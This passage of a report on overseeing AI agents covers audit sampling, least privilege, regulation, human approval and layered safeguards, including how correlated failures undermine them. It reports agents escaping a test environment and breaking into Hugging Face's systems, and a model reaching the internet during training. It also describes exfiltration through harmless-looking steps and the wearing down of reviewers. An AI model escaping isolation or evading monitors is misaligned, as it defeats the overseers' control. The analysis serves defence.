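chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − a × c)ⁿ

If the company audits 2% of actions and auditors catch 80% of the faults in those actions, they have a 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% chance of catching a fault that occurs once. If the fault occurs 100 times, their chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰, or about 80%.

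At the made-up company, this means 20 audits an hour, which cost $40 in total, or $0.04 per action. A recurring fault happens about 60 times, on average, before an auditor catches it. If each occurrence costs $50, the company loses about $3,000, which may be acceptable. If each costs $10,000, it loses more than $600,000. Random audits are therefore a good way to find small recurring faults but a poor way to guard against expensive ones.

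The 80% result depends on every audit being a fresh chance to notice the problem. But auditors may recognise 80% of the *kinds* of fault and always miss the rest. The chance of finding a fault that occurs 100 times is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), or 69%, and it cannot rise above 80% however often the fault occurs. In that case, auditors with different expertise would help more than extra audits.

To have an 80% chance of finding a fault within ten occurrences, the company would have to audit about 19% of all actions, at a cost of $380 an hour. Concentrating the audits on the riskiest actions is cheaper. Suppose the company gives 15 of its 20 hourly audits to the riskiest 100 of each hour's 1,000 actions. If a fault occurs ten times among those 100, the chance of finding it rises from 15% to 72%. Among the other 900 actions, the chance of finding a fault that occurs 100 times falls from 80% to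 36%. That is a good trade if the company has identified the riskiest actions correctly.

Finding a fault once can also lead to many repairs, because an engineer can then search the logs for other occurrences and undo them.

### Limiting the damage instead of watching

An agent that cannot do much damage needs less watching. The usual starting point is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. Bengio and colleagues call this one of the clearest areas of emerging agreement on managing agents' risks. If an agent that adjusts a website's layout cannot access payroll data, nobody has to check whether it has misused that data.

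*Agent-Native Applications* proposes writing the permitted actions, and the points where a person must decide, into a specification that separate software enforces, so the limits hold even if the agent does not restrain itself. A prototype of selected parts shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much effort it would take to keep the specification up to date in a busy company.

The main drawback of narrow permissions is the effort of maintaining them, because tasks change and someone has to approve each new kind of access. If approval takes days, agents sit idle and staff are tempted to grant far more access than a task needs. In security advice quoted by Bengio and colleagues, Huawei Cloud warns users not to grant permissions "with a single click to save time".

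A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must limit both file and network access, because an attacker who takes over an agent can use either to get around limits on the other. By default, OpenAI's Codex coding agents have no network access and can edit files only in the active workspace. But an agent without network access cannot download a package or look up documentation, so somebody has to maintain a list of exceptions.

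Test copies of live systems also need maintenance. A database change that takes a second on a copy with 1,000 rows may freeze a live database with 50 million. Filling the copy with real customer data creates another place the data could leak from.

Spending limits cap some losses directly, as long as the company adds up the limits for all its agents. A limit of $500 a day per agent still allows 50 agents to spend $25,000 a day. Similar limits can apply to the number of records an agent deletes or messages it sends. A limit that is too low stops legitimate work, and a person has to resolve each case.

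Backups can turn a permanent loss of data into a temporary one, but they can't undo a leak. With daily backups, the company can still lose up to a day of data. The agent must have no way to delete the backups, and engineers need to practise restoring them. Restoring one item may not be enough if the agent has since taken other steps that depend on it. Google Cloud therefore suggests grouping an agent's actions so that someone can reverse them together.

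Suppose the made-up company spends 40 hours of staff time a month on these measures, at $60 an hour, and another $1,600 on computing and storage. The total of $4,000 comes to $0.025 per action, which is what it would cost to have people review 1.25% of actions. If the number of agents doubled, the cost of these measures would grow much more slowly than the cost of review. However, they cannot catch mistakes in permitted actions, such as when an agent with permission to change prices sets the wrong price.

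### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. As Bengio and colleagues note, overseers must be able to intervene in the system or press a stop button, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest with remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

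The law's high-risk category includes listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would be in this category, but a coding agent that works on ordinary software usually would not. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

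A stop button is useful only if somebody is paying attention, and being able to reverse a decision doesn't help if its effects are permanent. So a company could build every control the article names and still need to decide which actions should wait for a person.

Singapore's AI risk guidelines for financial firms make the sorting more explicit. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued them on 7 October 2026, and they cover every financial institution and all forms of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that firms should meet the first set of expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports that the later set includes human oversight.

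The guidelines sort uses of AI by the harm that poor performance could do. Basic policies are enough for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, while credit decisions and insurance underwriting need much stricter controls. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that a firm stays accountable even if another company built the system.

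The November 2025 draft measured risk partly by how far a firm relies on an AI system, which Hogan Lovells says depends on the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight. A bank might therefore rate a use as less risky because a person approves every decision, even if that person approves by habit. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* reports that the draft told firms to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue, which partly guarded against this problem.

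MAS plans to consult firms in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. In the meantime, it has published a proposal, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), written with eight companies including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. Under SAFR, a bank would check an agent's identity, permissions and risk limits before a payment or trade goes through, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. Fintech News Singapore says the framework also sets out how firms can trigger human review before an action and record the decision.

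Agents increasingly act "at a speed beyond practical human intervention", according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS has not committed to making it mandatory.

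The guidelines and SAFR work at different levels. An agent that handles loan applications belongs in the strict group of uses, but most of its actions may be harmless, such as opening a document. A bank that applied the strictest control to every action would soon exhaust its reviewers.

### When approval requirements can relax

Bengio and colleagues would relax approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, because they consider it impossible for people to approve every action. Their companion report to the Singapore Consensus draws on input from leading AI developers, who would benefit from fewer approvals. The report is good evidence that the industry agrees on this approach, but not that the approach works.

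An agent's record should be long enough to show that its rate of harmful actions is below the break-even rate for review. As with audits that find nothing, the rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* after *n* harmless actions in a row. For the made-up company, a two-minute review breaks even at one harmful action in 5,000, so the record would need about 15,000 harmless actions in a row. If agents take 20 such actions an hour, that would take 750 working hours, or a little under five months.

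For an action that could cost $1 million, the break-even rate is one in 500,000, and the company would need a clean record of 1.5 million actions. At 20 actions an hour, that would take 39 years. A track record can therefore justify relaxing approval for common actions that could cause only modest losses, but almost never for rare actions that could be disastrous. For those, the company has to reduce the possible loss instead, for example with better backups.

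The record's reliability also depends on how well reviewers spot harmful actions. If they miss most of them, 15,000 approvals without a reported problem are weak evidence that the agent is safe. If a developer replaces the model behind the agent, some of the evidence no longer applies.

### Should a person approve every consequential action?

Some people would keep human approval for every consequential action, however good the agent's record, partly for the sake of accountability. When a person approves an action, someone identifiable had the authority to refuse and can be asked to justify the decision. A customer harmed by an action that nobody reviewed gains little from learning that its risk score was below a threshold.

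People affected by a decision may also want to contest it. Bengio and colleagues point out that Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives affected people a right to a meaningful explanation of some decisions. A bank will find it easier to explain a refused loan if someone thought about the reasons at the time.

The most practical argument is that a list of dangerous actions covers only the dangers somebody foresaw. But a reviewer might notice that an agent is about to send a cheerful discount offer to the families of customers who have died, even though no rule mentions such offers.

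All three arguments depend on the reviewer paying attention and having a real chance to say no. Otherwise, holding reviewers accountable makes them what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame when an automated system they barely control goes wrong. Google DeepMind researchers, cited by Bengio and colleagues, also expect attackers to target reviewers by wearing them down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

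Appeals also let people contest decisions, and they direct reviewers to cases where somebody sees a problem. But an appeal cannot undo permanent harm, and people who do not know that an agent harmed them cannot make one. Anthropic's test is weak evidence about whether people would catch dangers that no rule describes. The people in it rarely stopped a command that the automatic check had allowed, but those commands were obviously dangerous.

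The two sides are closer than they appear, since anyone who wants approval for all consequential actions must still decide which actions are consequential and find enough reviewers for them. They disagree mostly about how many actions should need approval and whether a good record should reduce that number.

Experiments could settle part of this. A company could randomly assign reversible but consequential actions either to human approval or to an automatic check with a right of appeal, and compare harm, delays and the number of mistakes corrected. It could plant unfamiliar kinds of harmful request to see whether reviewers notice dangers the rules don't cover. It could also count, from incident records, how many serious failures belonged to categories nobody had listed. If reviewers regularly stopped such failures, there would be a strong case for requiring human approval for every consequential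 action.

Error rates can't settle whether a person ought to decide who gets a loan. But on present evidence, requiring human approval is easiest to defend for actions that could cause serious and permanent harm, where a company can't collect enough experience to justify relaxing the requirement. If the harm would be reversible, reviewers could probably make better use of the same hours by doing audits and handling appeals.

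### How sorting goes wrong

An agent can do serious harm through steps that each look harmless. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, an agent copied invoice rows into an ordinary-looking file, then asked to send it. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI has told US officials that incidents may result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls".

To prevent this, a company can make an agent's permissions depend on what it has already done. An agent that has read customer data could lose the ability to send anything outside the company until a person has checked. Limits on quantity also need running totals, because an agent that may delete 100 records at a time can delete 100,000 in a thousand steps. With several agents, one could read the data and another could send it, so the company has to track the data as well as each agent. All these rules create extra false alarms,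 because agents often have good reasons to read customer data.

A sound classification can also go out of date. Customers may start to depend on a database that began as a test, or the agent may gain a new tool. Bengio and colleagues warn that an agent's behaviour can drift after approval as the agent accumulates memories and takes in new material, and they recommend monitoring for this without relying on the agent's own reports. A company should recheck its tiers after any change of model, tools or data, and after every serious incident. Exemptions from approval should have an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify renewing them.

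People also have reasons to put actions in the wrong tier. A team with a deadline may describe a risky change as routine. After an incident, managers tend to add approvals and rarely remove them, because nobody gets blamed for an unnecessary approval. Each added approval brings reviewers closer to the workload at which delays grow sharply.

Audit results can counter both pressures. If auditors keep finding serious faults among actions that go ahead without approval, those actions need a stricter tier. If reviewers catch most planted errors but find nothing wrong in thousands of real requests of the same kind, the company can consider moving those actions to a less strict tier, provided the worst plausible loss is small enough for thousands of clean requests to be adequate evidence.

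## Combining imperfect safeguards and knowing when to stop adding them

A company can protect the same action with several safeguards, such as narrow permissions, an automatic check and a later audit. Engineers call this defence in depth, a term borrowed from military strategy, where a defender who may lose the first line prepares others behind it.

### From reactors to AI models

A typical nuclear reactor keeps its fuel in ceramic pellets inside sealed metal tubes, which sit in a steel vessel within a thick concrete building. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, about half of the reactor's core melted, but the building kept most of the radioactive material inside.

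Chemical engineers turned the idea into a calculation. Suppose a fault that could make a tank overflow happens once every ten years. An operator who hears the alarm fails to act one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails one time in 100. Multiplying these figures gives one spill every 10,000 years. Under this method, called layers of protection analysis, engineers may count a safeguard only if it works independently of the others.

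The best-known picture of layered safeguards comes from the psychologist James Reason in the 1990s. Each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are mistakes people make on the spot, and others are weaknesses that designers or managers left in the system years earlier. The holes also open, close and move, so a company may be well protected until an engineer switches off a monitor for an update while the usual reviewer is on holiday.

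Aviation has a rule against relying on a single safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure in a civil aircraft. They call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes an egregious example of engineers failing to deal with such a fault. A faulty reading from one sensor could make the plane's software push its nose down.

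Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on safety-critical systems, found that the AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024 did not mention defence in depth. Those frameworks relied on testing and adjusting the model itself, an approach they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. More developers have since adopted layered safeguards. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reproduces a Swiss cheese diagram in its coverage of the *International AI Safety Report*.

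### The layers a frontier developer uses

OpenAI has published unusually detailed accounts of its safeguards since July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent harm, limit it or alert staff.

The first safeguard is **training**. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends cleaning up training tasks that a model can cheat on and penalising models that try. But the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models trained too hard to win human approval can become deceptive or flattering.

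**Input and output checks** stop harmful requests and answers that training did not prevent. Bengio and colleagues consider these filters very effective but note that they need extra computing and miss some attacks. For example, a user can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations.

**Account monitoring** looks for patterns in a user's behavior over time. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a 24-hour suspension for ChatGPT users flagged for seeking sexual material involving children, according to Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account and a report to the police.

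**Permissions** limit what an agent may do for its user. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that run all the time, each with its own computer. Users choose which apps to connect and can write their own rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts.

**Isolation** limits what a model can reach if it misbehaves. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack these barriers, with findings on escaping from virtual machines, reaching the internet by new routes and communicating between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

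**Incident response** begins when the other layers have failed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. OpenAI also recommends storing agents' records where nobody can alter them, so that investigators can trust them.

OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages. During training, when it knows least about how a model will behave, it depends mostly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees or customers use the model, it needs access to real systems, so OpenAI has to loosen the isolation and rely more on the model's training and the controls around it.

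### Why none of the safeguards needs to be excellent

Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, and any of them can stop an action, the share that gets past all three is

share let through = m₁ × m₂ × m₃ = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

The made-up company's agents take 16 harmful actions a month, and about one would get through every eight months. To do as well, a single safeguard would need a miss rate 1/25 that of each of these safeguards.

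A mediocre safeguard is also easier to measure than an excellent one. By the formula for planted cases, the company needs about 400 cases to measure a 20% miss rate to within four percentage points, and about 12,400 to measure a 0.8% miss rate with the same relative precision. But the company can multiply three separately measured rates only if the safeguards fail independently.

Bengio and colleagues argue qualitatively that preventing some harms may require a combination of safeguards, because individual safeguards have limits. For example, a developer could train a model to be safe, filter its inputs and outputs, and add a monitor. Their report supports the reasoning but doesn't establish a figure like 0.8%, because there is so little evidence from real use.

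OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the same reasoning to the decision to continue training a model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's guidelines combine isolation, monitoring and training for good behaviour. A developer would argue that the three together are enough, without having to prove that any one is enough alone. OpenAI calls such a case an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Engineers in those industries have failure records for valves and sensors, but nobody has a comparable record for a new model.

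### What every extra layer adds to the bill

The multiplication applies only to the harm that gets through. The layers' costs add up, because almost all actions are harmless and have to pass every layer.

So do false alarms if any layer can block an action. (In a staged monitor, by contrast, both stages must flag it.) If three layers each stop 0.4% of harmless actions, and their false alarms are independent, the total is

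share wrongly stopped = 1 − (1 − 0.004)³ = 1.2%

Even this small false-alarm rate matters because agents take many actions in a row. In a task of 50 harmless actions, one such layer has an 18% chance of interrupting the agent at least once. With three layers, the chance is 45%.

Suppose each layer costs the made-up company $0.002 per action in computing, and each false alarm takes a $2 review. Each layer's false alarms then cost $0.008 per action, four times as much as the computing. One layer therefore costs $0.01 per action, and three cost $0.03.

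A company can avoid most false alarms by raising an alarm only when more than one layer detects a problem. Reactors often use this method for automatic shutdown, so that one broken sensor cannot stop the plant.

| Rule for stopping an action | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three layers objects | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| At least two of three object | 10.4% | 0.005% |

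At the made-up company, the first rule is better because misses and false alarms together cost $0.03 per action, compared with $0.10 under the second. But if nobody reviews the blocks and each wrong one takes ten minutes of an engineer's time, worth $10, the second rule is better. It still costs $0.10 per action, while the first costs $0.13.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the computing bill is the smaller problem for a frontier developer too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. At the made-up company, 20% would be $0.004 per action. Stricter isolation took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays. In August, many research jobs were still waiting for their environments to be upgraded.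 OpenAI gives no dollar figure for the delays, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra protection was worth the cost.

### The stopping rule

Another layer is worth adding as long as

expected loss still getting through × share the new layer catches > cost of the new layer

At the made-up company, the expected loss before any checks is $1 per action. If every layer catches 80% of the harm that reaches it and costs $0.01, the company should stop after three.

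| Layer | Expected loss that reaches it | Loss it removes | Its cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.01 | $0.79 |
| Second | $0.20 | $0.16 | $0.01 | $0.15 |
| Third | $0.04 | $0.032 | $0.01 | $0.022 |
| Fourth | $0.008 | $0.0064 | $0.01 | −$0.0036 |

The fourth layer is as good as the first. It loses money only because the other three have left it so little to catch.

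For identical layers, the rule for the nth layer is

L × mⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − m) > c

where L is the expected loss per action before any checks, m is the miss rate and c is the cost of a layer. Here is how many layers the rule allows when each misses 20%.

| Expected loss per action | Layer costs $0.001 | Layer costs $0.01 | Layer costs $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| $1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| $10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
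| $1,000 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Making the loss a thousand times larger raises the number of layers worth adding only from three to eight, because each new layer is justified only when about five times as much is at stake as for the one before.

False alarms can affect how many layers are worth adding more than computing costs do. If each wrong block costs $10 instead of $2, a layer costs $0.042 per action, and the third is no longer worth adding. At $2, the third layer removes $5,120 of expected loss a month and costs $1,600 to run, which leaves $3,520 for maintenance. That covers about 59 hours of engineers' time, so if maintenance takes longer, the company should stop at two layers.

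The company can also add a layer to only some actions. The fourth layer removes 0.64% of an action's original expected loss, so it pays for itself on any action where that loss is above about $1.56. It would be worth adding for deleting live records but not for editing a project file.

All these figures assume that each layer catches 80% of what the others missed. In practice, harmful actions that got past three layers are likely to be harder to catch than average, so a company that trusts the table will probably add too many layers of the same kind. It should measure a new layer's catch rate on the harmful actions that the existing layers miss.

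Once several layers are in place, improving one may be better than adding another. With three layers at the made-up company, halving one layer's miss rate saves $0.004 per action. Halving its false-alarm rate saves just as much and may be easier. Kumari reports such an improvement in OpenAI's early internal tests, where a new image classifier found roughly as much child abuse material as the existing system but flagged 48% fewer images for people to review.

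### One strong safeguard or several weak ones

With a fixed budget, every extra layer leaves less money for the rest. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, OscarD (2025) sets out the case for concentrating the money on fewer layers.

Part of the case is that an intelligent attacker, unlike a mechanical fault such as a leaking valve, studies every layer and aims for its weakest point. A good enough attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. OscarD gives the example of government hackers, who can use flaws that nobody else knows about and will get through however many consumer firewalls and antivirus programs are in place.

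Several layers can also depend on the same thing. If alarms, cameras and electronic locks share one power supply, a single failure can disable them all. More layers make a system harder to understand, and each connection between them is another place for a mistake or an attack. A small budget may not cover several layers. If the made-up company has one engineer for the job, that engineer will probably do better to finish one monitor than to start three.

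Even the favourable calculation looks worse when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.8% chance of success, an attacker has about an even chance of succeeding within 87 attempts, and one who learns from each failure will need fewer. Account monitoring helps most against these repeated attempts. If the developer closes an account after ten attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls to about 8%, though opening another account would raise it again.

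Another commenter on the essay, zeshen, replies that safety engineers add a second barrier because even one that looks excellent may fail, not so that they can accept weaker barriers. OscarD answers that budgets are limited, so people still have to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones.

The better reply, which OscarD partly concedes, is that nobody can be sure a strong safeguard is as strong as it seems. Suppose the made-up company has a monitor that appears to miss only 0.1% of harmful actions. Taken at face value, it leaves an expected loss of $0.001 per action, and a second layer at $0.01 would be a waste. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the test was flawed and the monitor really misses half. The expected miss rate is then

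0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 50% = 2.6%

A second layer that catches 80% of what the first layer misses now saves about $0.02, twice its cost. Almost all its value comes from the possibility that the company is wrong about the first layer.

This reply supports adding a second layer much more strongly than adding a sixth, and it supports the second only if that layer doesn't share the first one's flaw. OscarD's argument is strongest when the threat is a far more capable AI system. In that case, according to the essay, one clear argument for safety whose every step people can check is better than many vague ones, though such arguments are hard to find. The essay also warns that researchers who find the central problem too difficult may build many minor defences instead, but it does not call for anyone to stop their current work.

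Bloomfield and Rushby suggest getting a strong layer without a perfect model by using a guard, a simple, separate system that keeps a complicated one within safe limits. For example, operators can protect a reactor by measuring a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, without knowing in detail what is happening in the core. A guard works well when checking a result is easier than producing it. At the made-up company, the guard could be a short program that blocks any command to delete more than 100 live records. Engineers could test it far more thoroughly than a language model. But no such program can determine whether "clean up the PR" gave an agent permission to overwrite shared history, so the company would still need a less reliable check for that.

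Every safeguard can also cause new problems. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay, which engineers must treat as a new hazard in case it fails. OpenAI's system for halting its research models stops their output if the system becomes unavailable. That is the safe choice, but it means a fault in the safeguard stops the research.

### Which safeguards to buy first

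Cheap checks should usually come first, but the order saves significant money only in a staged monitor, where the expensive check runs only on actions the cheap one flags. If both layers can block, nearly every action passes through both, whichever comes first.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes monitoring in three stages: probes screen activity, a model reviews whatever they flag, and an agent investigates the most suspicious cases and can run code to examine the evidence. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes pass. If the reviewer recognised 80% of the problems in that sample, a recurring problem that the probes always missed would have an even chance of being caught within 17 occurrences. Activity from frontier training runs and employees' use of the Codex coding agent goes straight to the reviewer, and OpenAI accepts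 that this takes more computing power.

The order in which a company *buys* safeguards matters more. Suppose the made-up company starts with an expensive layer that costs $0.15 per action and catches 90% of harm. This layer saves $0.90, so it passes the stopping rule, and so do two of the $0.01 layers after it. The company then pays $0.17 per action and has $0.004 of expected loss left. If it had started with the cheap layers, it would have bought three for $0.03, had $0.008 of expected loss left, and not needed the expensive one.

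A company should therefore first consider the options that reduce losses the most per dollar, and after each purchase check whether the older safeguards are still worth keeping.

### Preventing harm, detecting it and recovering from it

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a system as working normally, in error, stopped in a safe state, or failed with some loss. Engineers can make errors rarer, catch an error and correct it, shut the system down before the error does damage, or repair the damage afterwards. For an AI agent, the effects multiply:

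expected loss = chance of a harmful action × share nobody stops in time × loss nobody can repair

Halving any of the three halves the expected loss, so the company should choose whichever is cheapest to halve.

Detection helps only if someone can act before the damage is done. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's models used a network configuration error to reach the internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Isolation failed, but monitoring caught the breach, which is how layered safeguards are meant to work. However, an 18-minute delay before human review would be far too long for an agent that can delete a database in one second.

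An intrusion that takes days leaves more time. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring. The monitoring raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September breach, because OpenAI designed the monitoring after the incident and knew what it needed to catch.

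Responding to alerts also interrupts work. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the September breach. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's teams are expected to pause the affected activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule makes it harder for a busy team to ignore an alert, but it also stops work whenever a false alert takes more than half an hour to resolve.

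Bengio and colleagues extend the idea of recovery from the developer to society, which can resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt so that the next one does less damage. Their examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone who had obtained dangerous instructions from an AI system, and plans for responding to cyberattacks. Such measures could work even if every safeguard at the developer had failed, but Bengio and colleagues find little concrete evidence of how effective most of them are against harm from AI.

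The same reasoning applies to backups at the made-up company. Suppose the damage-limiting measures described earlier, which cost $0.025 per action, would halve the average loss. If the company bought them first, they would save $0.50 per action. After two automatic layers that each catch 80% of the harm, they would save only $0.02, less than they cost. But if those two layers together let through 10% of the harm instead of the expected 4%, the backups would save $0.05, twice their cost. Backups work even when no monitor recognises the harm, so they are most valuable when the company has overestimated its monitors.

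## Testing whether safeguards fail together

Three layers that each miss 20% of harmful actions let through only 0.8% if their misses are unrelated. A shared failure is a case that gets past several safeguards for the same reason, and a small number of these can make the true figure much higher. Safeguards can share failures even when different people build them independently. If two teams at the made-up company each build a monitor without speaking to each other, both monitors may still let an agent overwrite shared history after a user asks it to "clean up the PR", because the request is unclear.

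### How hard cases break the multiplication

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the effect for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They studied a method in which several teams each write a program to the same requirements, all the programs run at once, and the majority answer is used. Their central quantity, θ(x), is the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x. For safeguards, θ(x) is the chance that a randomly chosen safeguard of some kind misses harmful action x.

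If a company picks two such safeguards independently, the chance that both miss action x is θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful actions gives

chance that both miss = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. Simple multiplication predicts the squared average. Since variance is never negative, two safeguards of the same kind can't be expected to beat that prediction, and they match it only if every case is equally hard.

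Eckhardt and Lee give the example of two similar coins. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another, equally likely set. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, and if the two were independent, both would land tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26%, because the same conditions affect both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

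The gap is much wider when failures are rare and concentrated in a few hard cases. In one of their hypothetical examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program. A majority vote among five programs would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000 if failures were unrelated, but it cuts the rate by a factor of only about 100 because the programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs.

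Now suppose that 5% of harmful actions at the made-up company get past every layer of the kind it uses. If each layer still misses 20% overall, it must miss about 15.8% of the remaining actions, and n layers let through

5% + 95% × 0.158ⁿ

| Number of layers | Let through if misses are unrelated | Let through if 5% pass every layer | Saved per action by the last layer, in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
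| 1 | 20% | 20% | $0.80 |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | $0.126 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.4% | $0.020 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% | $0.003 |

With three layers that tend to miss the same harmful actions, one gets through about every five weeks, compared with every eight months if the layers fail independently. At $0.01 per action, a fourth layer costs about three times what it saves, and adding more similar layers will never reduce the share of harmful actions that get through below 5%. Testing one layer at a time can't reveal this overlap, because each layer misses 20% of harmful actions in both cases.

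A majority vote among layers can miss more hard cases than a single layer would. If three layers each miss a certain kind of action 60% of the time, and their misses on that kind are independent, a rule that requires two of them to flag the action misses it 65% of the time. If any one layer can stop the action, the three together miss it only 22% of the time.

Overlap has the advantage of reducing false alarms. Three layers that each stop 0.4% of harmless actions together stop about 1.2% if their false alarms are unrelated, but only 0.4% if they all stop the same ones. A company that makes its layers more different should therefore expect fewer misses but more false alarms.

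### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in real programs. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its answers with those of a trusted reference program.

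Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If failures had been unrelated, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software research blog Shape of Code.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give wrong results when a computer rounds numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults occurred at both universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of them.

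Knight and Leveson suggest that debugging may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If the same is true of AI safeguards, then as a company fixes the misses it finds, shared failures will make up a growing share of those that remain. Overlap measured before a round of fixes would then understate the overlap afterwards.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. It showed that failures were related, but not that extra programs are useless. In their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) concluded that using different versions improves reliability, but that researchers disagree about how much. To predict the gain, engineers have to estimate how closely the failures are related, which the review describes as hard.

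### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They had 23 language models, running in coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, write the missile program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 opening tests.

In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, while about 115 would be expected if their failures were unrelated. Most of the failures came from a geometry problem that asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be much smaller.

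Using different coding tools made identical failures only somewhat less common. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least one test, 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%) failed exactly the same tests, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%). None of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed any test, so adding one would have exposed the geometry mistake, but nobody could have known beforehand which tool would avoid it.

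Majority votes among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. One very poor program accounted for 218 of the 387, so outvoting it produced much of the improvement. But the worst groups of three failed on 419 tests, apparently because two or more members made the same mistake.

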